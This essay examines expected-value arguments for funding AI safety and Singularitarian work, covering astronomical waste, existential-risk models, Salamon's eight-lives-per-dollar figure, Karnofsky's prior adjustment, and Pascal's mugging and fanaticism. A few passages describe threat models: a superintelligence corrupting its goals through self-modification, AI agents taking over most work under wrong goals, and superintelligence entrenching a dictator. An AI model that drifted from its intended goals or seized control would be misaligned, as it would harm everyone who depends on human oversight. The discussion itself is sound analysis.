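| A brain needs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. | Rough estimates of the brain's processing power |
| Simulated people would have experiences like ours. | A theory of the mind |
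| Failing to create a happy person is a loss. | Total utilitarianism |

Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Someone who rejects this view can agree that the supercluster has room for 10³⁸ people but still see no reason to fill it.

Bostrom argued that many other views lead to the same conclusion, as long as they hold that a good life counts no less because many others exist, and that it counts the same whenever someone lives it. He thought a view could relax both conditions somewhat, but it can't relax the second by much. At a constant discount of 1 per cent a year, 10²² lives lived five thousand years from now would count for fewer than three lives today.

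Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) cites a later estimate by Bostrom that humanity's whole future could contain 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate brains in computers. Bostrom argued that the figure would matter even if it had only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. The expected number of lives would then be 10⁵⁰, so lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation.

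### Why safety counts for more than speed

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though delay loses ten trillion lives a second. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now can bring colonization forward by only years or decades. Suppose that the galaxies' resources stay usable for a billion years and run down evenly. A delay of ten million years then wastes 1 per cent of them, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that humanity never uses them at all. Bostrom likewise estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

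On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that later writers typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, although Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

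The sum is much smaller if only people now alive count. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Lowering its probability by one percentage point would therefore be equivalent to saving 40 years of life for each of 60 million people, about as many as die each year from all causes. This is an excellent result, but Bostrom placed extinction, counted this way, "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. A donor with this view would have to compare particular projects to see which did the most good.

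The stakes grow again if some people now alive will live long enough to use the resources of the stars. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent, given forecasters' poor record. He imagined lives that last for billions of subjective years, with greatly expanded minds. Whether this makes the stakes astronomical depends on how much good extra resources do for one person. Bostrom noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means. But he thought advanced technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers, which might not have the same diminishing returns. A person with this view also has a reason for haste that the total utilitarian lacks, because she has to be alive when the benefits arrive.

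### How long the future lasts

Bostrom's figures describe what humanity could have if it survived long enough to take it. Thorstad, who also attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion, has used a simple model to show how much this condition matters. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

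v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth 4v. Suppose somebody removes this century's risk entirely. Humanity is then certain to get v this century, and afterwards faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total is 5v, so the gain is only v.

The gain is v for any value of r, since removing this century's risk always adds one safe century to the front of the same series. So, contrary to what one might expect, preventing a catastrophe does no more good in a more dangerous world. If the world stays dangerous, preventing this century's catastrophe mostly postpones extinction to a later century.

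The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and s in every later century, the future is worth 0.8 × v/s, and removing this century's risk adds 0.2 × v/s.

| Risk in each later century | Value of the future | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | v |
| 5% | 16v | 4v |
| 1% | 80v | 20v |
| 0.1% | 800v | 200v |

Humanity would need to be even safer than in the last row to fill the Virgo Supercluster. Light takes more than a hundred million years to cross it, so settling it would take far more than 100,000 centuries. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving even 100,000 centuries is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. For a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about seven in a million per century.

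Benevolent superintelligence is supposed to bring this lasting safety. If it lowered the later risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would raise the value of the future from 4v to 800v. Making this outcome one percentage point more likely would be worth about 8v, while removing all of this century's risk in a world that stayed dangerous would be worth only v. The Singularitarian therefore has a much better case than someone who prevents a single war or plague, provided that the safety lasts.

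Lasting safety also matters to someone who counts only people now alive. Suppose that a superintelligence ended ageing and every other cause of death except human extinction. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent a century, a person could expect to live about four more centuries. At 0.1 per cent, the figure would be nearly 100,000 years.

### Would a superintelligence make the future safe?

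*So You Want to Save the World*, a guide to open problems for people who wanted to help, cites Yudkowsky for the claim that AI could destroy humanity but, "if done right", could also save it from all other existential risks. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the Institute's summary of its case, lists "long-term nuclear risks" among the dangers that a smarter-than-human AI could help avert. The AI might do so by settling disputes, or by detecting and stopping anyone who was building a weapon.

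If a benevolent superintelligence removed every danger that people create, natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes would remain. Humans have survived these for about 3,000 centuries. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a century, they would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving that long, so the natural risk is probably lower. Only survivors can look back on such a record, which weakens the evidence, but 0.1 per cent a century is not an absurd guess for the risk in a world the superintelligence protects.

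The present may also be an unusually dangerous period. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues on his blog Cold Takes that economic growth cannot continue at its recent rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain it. If new technology is the main source of danger, and technological progress has to slow down, the danger may pass. But existing weapons would remain dangerous, so people would still need some protection against them.

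Settling other planets could provide some of that protection. If ten settlements each had a 20 per cent risk of destruction in a century, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. Distance would work well against an asteroid or a plague, but not against a hostile superintelligence that could reach every settlement, in which case the ten risks would not be independent.

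A superintelligent guardian would also have to stay benevolent. It might fail to keep its goals even if it tried to, as Bostrom expected it would. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that an AI might have to make a million changes to its own code without one of them being catastrophic. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 per cent. They hoped designers could give strong guarantees about an AI's motives, since computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for the large AI systems that companies now train.

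Stability also doesn't guarantee safety. Cold Takes suggests that this century's changes could lead to a "stable, galaxy-wide civilization". A civilization might also be stable if a dictator used superintelligence to stay in power for a billion years. The risk of extinction would be very low, but each century might be worth much less than v, or even have negative value. Under the usual definition, this would be an existential catastrophe even though everyone survived.

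Nobody knows how likely lasting safety is, but a donor can include her doubts in the sum. Suppose that she gives it a 10 per cent chance and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent a century. Removing this century's risk is then worth

0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v = 20.9v.

If she gives lasting safety only a 1 per cent chance, the gain falls to about 3v, and at one in a million it is back to almost exactly v. Lasting safety does not have to be likely for the payoff to be large, but she needs some reason to put its chance at 10 per cent rather than one in a million.

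### Eight lives for a dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave the opening and closing talks at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she compared intelligence to leverage, because a mind with little physical power can find ways to use it to move much more. She argued that a controlled intelligence explosion could save humanity, but that its designers would have to get it right the first time. Her closing talk estimated the value of working on this problem.

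A live report of that talk in The New Atlantis (2009) gives two of her inputs: a 7 per cent risk from AI, which the reporter took to mean the chance of the world ending, and about seven billion lives affected. The best-known result comes from further steps that the report does not describe. In the comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), a reader who cited the transcript quoted her as saying "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives", the same figure she gave for half a day of work.

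People often cite this as a claim that a dollar given to the Institute saves eight lives. The division is correct, but her defenders said she was estimating the value of work towards a good outcome in general, not of gifts to one organization. She had warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also said that the bargain seemed robust and that it might shrink tenfold if AI developed slowly. She later lowered her estimate, though she still considered it high, and said she would not call any particular calculation robust.

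On Salamon's inputs, a 7 per cent chance of losing seven billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives. At her rate of eight lives saved per dollar, $61 million would remove the entire danger. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers on the risks of AI. At that rate, his gift alone would have saved 80 million people in expectation and removed about a sixth of the danger, which is hard to believe. Her figure could at most have been right for the first dollars spent.

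The Institute was small enough for first dollars to matter. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff for GiveWell and recorded expenses of about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Salamon $36,000, while some research fellows received room, board and $1,500 a month. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the Institute raised in the previous year. He later endorsed the Institute in the fundraising appeal as "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

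If each dollar saved eight lives, doubling that budget for a year would have saved four million people in expectation, equivalent to a one-in-1,750 chance of preventing extinction. That chance does not sound ridiculous for an organization working almost alone on a serious problem. But an extra dollar saves lives only once somebody finds a use for it, and when Karnofsky asked whether more funding would let the Institute do substantially more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more money. They thought a future project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year.

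Karnofsky accepted that building Friendly AI before an unfriendly one would be enormously beneficial, but he doubted that this team's work would help. He also rejected the argument that an infinitesimal chance of success could justify supporting the project, and the staff agreed.

### A sum with its steps shown

In 2011, participants in a training camp on rationality produced an estimate with every step visible. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* imagines that a single researcher, chosen at random, has the insight that leads to AI, and that humanity survives only if this researcher takes safety seriously. The post puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent. It supposes that a hundred good papers would persuade 30 per cent of researchers to take safety seriously, and that each paper costs $100,000. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

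0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000) = 3 in a billion.

Multiplied by seven billion people, this comes to 21 lives per dollar. The post gives "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten. The error doesn't change the post's conclusion, since even two lives per dollar is ten thousand times better than a charity that saves one life for $5,000. The post describes its result as so large that it casts doubt on the model. It concludes that this would still be an extraordinarily good deal unless a further penalty cut the payoff at least a thousandfold, and reports finding no such penalty.

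Some of the replies did reduce the estimate. One was that competition favours careless projects, because they save time by skipping precautions, so the first team to succeed is not a random choice. Another was that researchers may believe safety matters without acting on that belief. If each of these replies cut the estimate tenfold, a dollar would still save 0.2 lives, a thousand times as many as a dollar given to the charity that saves a life for every $5,000.

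Yudkowsky's objection was more damaging. If the researcher who would have built the first AI decides to stop, the next one in line builds it instead. Persuasion then only delays the first AI, unless somebody else uses the delay to build a Friendly AI. On his view, the model had left out the hardest part of the problem, and no sensible adjustment to the price of a paper would fix that. Another reply said that the Institute did not endorse the model. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had given no figure for lives per dollar and had invited readers to suggest cost-benefit analyses.

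### A handful of people and an industry

When the Singularity Institute began in 2000, very few people worked on making a future superintelligence benevolent. GiveWell reported in 2015 that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, each had an annual budget of about $1 million. By 2026, the leading AI companies had their own safety staff.

People usually solve the easiest parts of a problem first, so an extra dollar achieves less as more people work on it. If every doubling of yearly spending on safety removes the same amount of risk, an extra dollar does half as much good each time spending doubles. The table starts from Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar and the Institute's budget of $500,000.

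| Yearly spending on safety | Lives saved by an extra dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 8 | 13 cents |
| $12 million | 0.33 | $3 |
| $500 million | 0.008 | $125 |
| $20 billion | 0.0002 | $5,000 |

The second row is roughly the field in 2015, if Musk's whole gift counts as one year's spending. The last two rows are illustrations. On these assumptions, safety work is more cost-effective than the $5,000 charity until the field spends $20 billion a year. But if Salamon's starting figure was a thousand times too high, the charity becomes equally cost-effective when the field spends only $20 million a year, not much more than in 2015. The comparison therefore depends more on the accuracy of Salamon's figure, which nobody could check in 2009, than on the growth of the field.

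An extra worker may also be able to do more now than in 2000. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. In the early years, people did not know which problem to work on. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare, then decided that this was the wrong problem. Researchers in 2026 can test proposed safeguards on existing powerful systems.

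They also have more to keep up with. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that effort on AI research had recently tripled each year. If safety work doubled each year while AI research effort tripled, its size relative to that effort would fall by almost nine-tenths in five years. The safety field could then be much more crowded than before and still be too small for its task.

Crowding is a bigger problem for someone who gives money to bring superintelligence sooner. Suppose that its date depends only on how much people spend on AI. If the whole effort costs $1 million a year, a gift of $100,000 brings the date forward by about five weeks, but if it costs $500 billion a year, the same gift brings it forward by six seconds. The donor who compared AI research with malaria nets needed at least twelve seconds for her gift to match the nets, even if she was certain that the machine would be benevolent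 and end nearly all deaths. The nets are therefore the better gift when AI spending is $500 billion a year. In 2000, a gift could have brought the date forward by much more, but nobody knew which research would lead to superintelligence.

### When the effort makes things worse

Added effort can also lower the probability of a good outcome. *So You Want to Save the World* acknowledges that most of the work it recommends on safe designs would also bring unfriendly AI closer and make it easier to build. It accepts this risk because without such work people could build only unfriendly AI. This argument has some force if unfriendly AI is coming soon anyway, but it is weaker if the research is the reason it comes soon.

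The Institute's staff raised this worry in 2011, when they told Karnofsky that publishing general knowledge about building AI could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission". But in the same interview they cited, as a sign of outside approval, that Google's artificial general intelligence team had hired a friend of their community. A thoughtful hire might make the team more careful, or just help it finish sooner. The New Atlantis reported that Salamon ended her closing talk by urging people to fund AI research as well as the Institute. If she meant AI research in general, and not only safety research, a gift to it could have helped create the danger that a gift to the Institute was meant to reduce.

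Secrecy protects against some of this harm, but it makes the work harder to judge. Karnofsky wanted achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as patents, publications or commercial products, before he trusted the team's unusual claims. He suggested that the team could develop harmless products, such as speech recognition, but the staff broadly disagreed. If an institute keeps its best results secret, donors have little evidence that it can make a difference, or that the difference would be good.

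Suppose that a project has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. With eight billion people alive, a certain success would be worth 8,000 lives. The expected value of the project is

0.55 × 8,000 − 0.45 × 8,000 = 800 lives.

If the donor has misjudged the odds by ten percentage points and the chance of success is only 45 per cent, the project has an expected loss of 800 lives. Counting future generations does not make her decision easier, because with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake instead of eight billion, the possible harm grows as much as the possible benefit. She still has to find out whether the chance of success is above or below one half.

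## Can one intervention be so much better than all the others?

Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar is 40,000 times what a charity achieves if it saves one life for every $5,000. Many people reject such a figure before finding any mistake in the calculation. Some think the estimate is too rough to trust. Others doubt that any use of money is so much better than the rest, or object to letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide what people do.

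### Three good reviews

Karnofsky made the case against rough estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). In one of his examples, one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly choose the second, even though the first has the higher average. BeerAdvocate deals with the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

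The imaginary reviews act as a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. Karnofsky argued that donors should likewise adjust estimates of lives saved per dollar towards a prior, and adjust rougher estimates more. If donors rank charities by the estimates alone, a charity ranks higher by publishing a hopeful guess than by disclosing disappointing results.

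Choosing the highest of many estimates makes the problem worse. If a hundred charities are equally good, and the estimate for each is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate will usually be about 300 times too high. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, and lists Karnofsky's adjustment among the proposed solutions.

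In 2010 William MacAskill, then writing as Will Crouch, defended a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. He pointed out that even if the 26 per cent of its budget spent on advocacy and other activities were wasted, a year of healthy life would cost only $4.60 instead of $3.40. GiveWell then checked the source of the $3.40 figure and found mistakes that had made deworming look about a hundred times cheaper than it was. MacAskill's allowance for waste was far too small to cover an error of that size. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* concludes that donors should examine a charity from many angles instead of relying on one calculation.

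### From a million to four

The adjustment is easiest in logarithms because charities can differ by powers of ten. Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and that, before seeing any estimate, a donor thinks a new charity's value is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of one power of ten. She then expects about two-thirds of charities to be within a factor of ten of the typical one, and about 95 per cent within a factor of a hundred.

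Somebody now gives her an estimate that one charity is a million times as good as the typical one. This is roughly what Salamon's figure implies, if a charity that saves a life for $5,000 is itself 25 times as good as the typical one. The estimate is very rough, with a standard error of three powers of ten. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the donor should give the estimate a weight of

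1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 0.1.

The logarithm of a million is 6, and a tenth of that is 0.6, so her new median is 10^0.6, or about 4. She thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below this. After seeing an estimate that the charity is a million times as good as the typical one, she believes it is probably about four times as good.

Expected value depends on the mean, which is higher than the median because a few of the possible values are enormous. The estimate raises the mean from about 14 to about 43. A better estimate would change the result drastically.

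| Typical error of the estimate | New median | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1,000 | 4 | 43 |
| A factor of 100 | 16 | 130 |
| A factor of 10 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| A factor of about 3 | 63,000 | 107,000 |

In the top row, a charity with solid evidence that it is 50 times as good as the typical one would be slightly better than the AI project. In the third row, the AI project would be about 75 times better than that charity. A donor who divided the million by ten to be cautious would get 100,000, which is far too high unless the estimate is very good.

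The size of the error depends on how the estimate was made. If you multiply nine independent guesses and each is typically off by a factor of ten, the product is off by about √9 = 3 powers of ten. If each guess is off by only a factor of two, the error is about 0.9 powers of ten, and the estimate deserves slightly more than half the weight. Estimates of lives saved by AI research depend on guesses about when superintelligence will arrive, how dangerous it is and what a research paper changes, and few people could defend all of those to within a factor of two.

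### How rare are extraordinary charities?

The philosopher Toby Ord, who founded the charity Giving What We Can, replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post. Ord agreed that donors should pull estimates towards a prior, but he thought the bell curve was the wrong shape for some cases, including those with enormous stakes. In the prior above, only about one charity in a billion is a million times as good as the typical one. Under a power law, such charities are still rare, but much more common than that.

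*Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* fitted a power law and a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to estimates for 93 global health programmes. The two fit equally well. The power law had an exponent of 1.11, which would make about one programme in nine million a million times as good as the median.

The shape of the prior determines how heavily a donor should discount claims as they grow. If an estimate has a typical error of a factor of ten, the lognormal prior shrinks a claim of one million a thousandfold at the median, and a claim of one trillion a millionfold. The power law shrinks both about 360-fold. A donor who uses the power law can therefore be quite sceptical and still conclude that a charity with a large enough estimate is thousands of times better than the rest.

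A sample of 93 programmes is too small to show how often a one-in-a-billion programme occurs. Errors in the estimates also make extraordinary programmes seem more common than they are. Simulations in the same analysis showed that the true exponent would be about 1.8 if the errors were twice as large as in its main case. A millionfold advantage would then be even rarer than under the lognormal prior.

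Karnofsky did not claim to know the right prior. He thought his intuition drew on more experience than he could write down, but he admitted that relying on it can be an excuse for believing what one wants. A reader, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He assumed that a good health programme saves a life for an estimated $100 and that this puts it among the top 5 per cent of charities. The typical charity then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95 per cent of charities differ by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of ten thousand.

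Experience can also be a poor guide to something new. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, wrote in the same discussion that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. He did not expect ever to have to choose in practice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that relieves poverty. He now runs an AI company and warns about the technology's dangers. A prior built from the charities and risks of 2011 would have made that change hard to foresee, but this does not show that any particular estimate from 2011 was right.

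### A large danger and a weak charity

Karnofsky thought that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame many people laughed at the subject (GiveWell 2010). But he did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, he argued that its plan might even increase the danger. He imagined that its staff had built an AI they considered Friendly and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked their proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them and learn from the results.

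Karnofsky thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. A tool works out a plan and displays it, while an agent carries out the best plan it finds. Google Maps, for example, displays a route but does not drive the car. A superintelligent tool could help people study how to make an agent safe. It might also make all the Institute's earlier work irrelevant. Karnofsky thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant or unimportant.

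Karnofsky judged the organization just as harshly. It had few publications for its size, few impressive endorsements and no achievements that outsiders could easily recognize. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization.

Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute by then, accepted many of the complaints about its past management and said he was already working on them. But he disagreed that tools would solve the problem. He argued that a tool can give an answer that leads to disaster when people act on it, and that agents are so useful that somebody will build one even if most teams are careful enough to build only tools. He also said the case for the Institute did not require a sudden jump to superintelligence, because machines that gradually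 took over most work could be just as dangerous if they had the wrong goals.

Both men were partly right. Companies now sell AI agents, as Muehlhauser's argument about incentives implied they would. But they shape these agents' behaviour through training and repeated testing, in which the Institute's early mathematical work on Friendly AI has played little part. The Institute could therefore be right about the danger even if its donors have had little influence over it.

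### How far charities differ

Evidence from global health suggests that some good projects do far more good than others. If they all did about the same amount, even a perfect estimate might show little advantage to building benevolent superintelligence. In 2013 Ord analysed about a hundred health programmes in developing countries by the years of illness each prevented per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) reports that the best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 50 times as cost-effective as the median. If two programmes were picked at random, the better one would on average be 100 times as effective as the other.

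Most people don't expect differences like these. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020), Caviola, Schubert and colleagues found that lay people thought the best charities for the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts estimated about 100 times. A donor's feeling that no charity could be so much better than another is therefore weak evidence that none is.

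But a 50-fold advantage is far smaller than a million-fold one. In a lognormal distribution, the best of a hundred programmes is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the median. If it is 50 times as good as the median, one standard deviation is about 0.7 powers of ten. The prior in the worked example had a standard deviation of one power of ten, so it already gave extraordinary projects a somewhat higher probability than these figures imply.

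Health programmes may be the wrong comparison for AI research. In the discussion of *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, its author agreed that the figures understate the spread because they leave out research and advocacy. A research project can fail or lead to a vaccine that the whole world uses. But a donor has to choose before she knows which projects will succeed. If one project in a thousand produces a vaccine and nobody can tell beforehand which, all thousand have the same expected value.

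### Side effects and other donors

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued in 2014 that charities differ much less in expected value than their main results suggest. Many differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, he thought, because everything a charity does has side effects. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main task and charity B scores 1. On three other kinds of effect, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The ratio of the totals is

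(1,000 + 10 + 40 − 20) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 147.

A gap of a thousand has shrunk to less than 150, although A is still much better.

This reasoning especially weakens arguments that rely on the size of the future. Suppose a dollar given to AI research improves the chance of a good long-term future by some amount, and a dollar given to malaria nets improves it by a thousandth as much, perhaps because healthier countries are more stable. If the future could contain 10³⁸ lives, both dollars affect all of them, so the number of lives cancels out when we compare the two. The first dollar is about a thousand times as good as the second, not 10³⁰ times.

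The comparison then depends on the factor of a thousand, which nobody has measured. It might be a million, or the nets might make the long-term future slightly worse. Tomasik accepts that side effects can be harmful. He argues persuasively that they are very unlikely to be so close to zero that two ordinary charities differ by a factor of 10³⁰. But concluding that the factor is 100 requires estimating the side effects, and those estimates are at least as rough as the ones Karnofsky criticized.

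Disasters that don't cause extinction also have long-term effects. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a wider class that includes disasters most people would survive. A nuclear war that killed a billion people could change which countries build superintelligence and how carefully they do it. Preventing the war would then be partly a way to improve the outcome of superintelligence.

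Tomasik also argued that the best charities tend to find other donors. He guessed that research on controlling advanced AI received about $1 million a year in funding in 2014, and he expected the field to grow if the problem was real. By 2017 he thought it largely had. If later donors would have paid for the same research anyway, an early gift mainly made it happen sooner. But Tomasik acknowledged that early gifts may also have attracted the later donors, in which case the indirect effect of those gifts could be very large.

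A Singularitarian could accept all this, because the conclusion only requires AI research to come first, however narrowly. But the size of the margin affects what individuals should do. If AI research is a million times as good as nursing, a gifted nurse should probably retrain even if she would make a poor researcher. If it is only ten times as good, and she is twenty times better as a nurse than as a researcher, she should stay in nursing.

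### The most influential century

AI research can be extraordinarily effective only if people today have unusual influence over the future. MacAskill questioned whether they do in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). He asked when an altruist concerned with the long term would most want an extra unit of resources to spend. He argued that if humanity may have a very long future, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that time were now. People's knowledge and power to shape events have also grown over the centuries, which suggests that later generations will be better placed to influence the future than this one.

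Suppose that humanity will last for 10,000 centuries and that each is equally likely to be the most influential. Ours then has a prior chance of one in 10,000. Suppose also that the signs people point to, such as rapid progress in AI, are a thousand times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other. Seeing those signs raises the chance that ours is the most influential to only about 9 per cent.

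The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis: Reply to MacAskill* that the definition of influence was ambiguous and that neither of MacAskill's arguments established his conclusion. There is reason to doubt that every century should start with an equal chance of being the most influential. People can go extinct only once, and an irreversible choice by an early generation leaves later ones less to decide. If the most influential century must be one of the first hundred with advanced technology, and ours is one of those, then ours has a prior chance of one in a hundred. The same evidence then raises that chance to about 91 per cent.

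A donor has reason to spend now if her money would do more good today than if she saved it, even if she doesn't live in the most influential century of all. At 5 per cent interest, $100,000 grows to about $13 million in a hundred years, so a dollar spent today would have to do more than 130 times as much good as one spent then. If superintelligence arrives in 20 years and settles most of what follows, waiting until just before it arrives would multiply her money by less than three. In later work with Moorhouse, MacAskill himself expects AI to bring a century's technological progress in under a decade. This makes the case for waiting a hundred years much weaker, though waiting five years may still make sense.

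### Best for everything

In *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (2016), the doctor Gregory Lewis imagined a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, he assures her that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If the two standards were unrelated, the best of a hundred charities by one would have a one in a hundred chance of being the best by the other.

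Singularitarians said that their project was the best way to end disease and poverty, prevent nuclear war and give everyone endless life. They can explain this convergence better than the opera lover can, because they think one powerful mind would produce all these results. Similarly, a new source of cheap electricity could be the best thing for hospitals, factories and farms at once. Convergence is therefore less suspicious the better a common cause explains it, and the singularitarians' explanation works better for curing diseases than for settling conflicts over what people want.

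The Institute's history is more troubling. It first asked for support mainly to build superintelligence sooner, and later mainly to make it safe, but its staff and supporters still considered it one of the best places in the world to give. Its work did change along with its reasons, and people who discover that a technology is dangerous may be well placed to deal with the danger. But the staff and supporters kept their conclusion after losing the original argument for it, and their wishes may be part of the reason, since many of them already loved computers and wanted to work on AI.

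### Pascal's mugging

A third group of critics would object to the argument even if the estimate were perfect. In a thought experiment Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people unless he gets it. He is almost certainly lying. But if the number of people is large enough, the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars, however small the chance that he is telling the truth. This case is known as Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager.

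Karnofsky used his adjustment to escape the mugger. He put the value of ordinary actions on a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If somebody claims that an action is worth X, and the claim is so rough that its error is also X, the adjusted value is

X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. The mugger makes his threat less effective by exaggerating it. This result depends on the bell curve, which makes huge values almost impossible, and on Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the prior were a power law instead, a large enough threat could still succeed.

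The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different defence. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a billion others, so the prior chance of being such a person should fall in proportion to the number of people at stake. The large number and the small chance then cancel. But this scepticism can become almost impossible to overcome. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who starts with a small enough prior should still disbelieve the mugger after watching him tear open the sky.

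Bostrom's calculations about the future have a similar form. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he estimated that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives if it stayed habitable for a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

This equals a hundred million lives, for a change in risk too small for anyone to detect. The calculation leaves out what the reduction costs. If it costs a billion dollars, saving each life costs $10. If it costs a trillion dollars, saving each life costs $10,000, and malaria nets are a better buy, counting only the lives they save directly.

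### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of enough value is better than any certain modest good. It is harder to reject than it seems, because every alternative has an unattractive consequence, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*.

Suppose a dying woman has a ticket that guarantees her one more year of happy life. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. It seems foolish to refuse. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and reduces her chance of winning by only another 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, her chance of getting anything is about two in 10²², so she will almost certainly die at once.

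She has three options, and each is a general position in decision theory.

| Position | What she does | What is hard to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | She makes every trade. | She gives up a certain year for almost no chance of anything. |
| Timidity | She refuses some trade along the way. | She turns down a prize ten times as large, or even vastly larger, to avoid a 0.1 per cent reduction in her chances. |
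| Intransitivity | She thinks each ticket better than the last, but the final ticket worse than the first. | Her preferences go round in a circle, so a trader could take her money at every step. |

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argued that people who reject it may have to let irrelevant facts influence their choices. For instance, one way to reject fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be, so that extra happy lives count for less as the total approaches the limit. A donor deciding between two charities would then need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, although neither charity can affect them. Without knowing about the past, she might even have to choose the second charity despite knowing that she would prefer the first whatever she learned.

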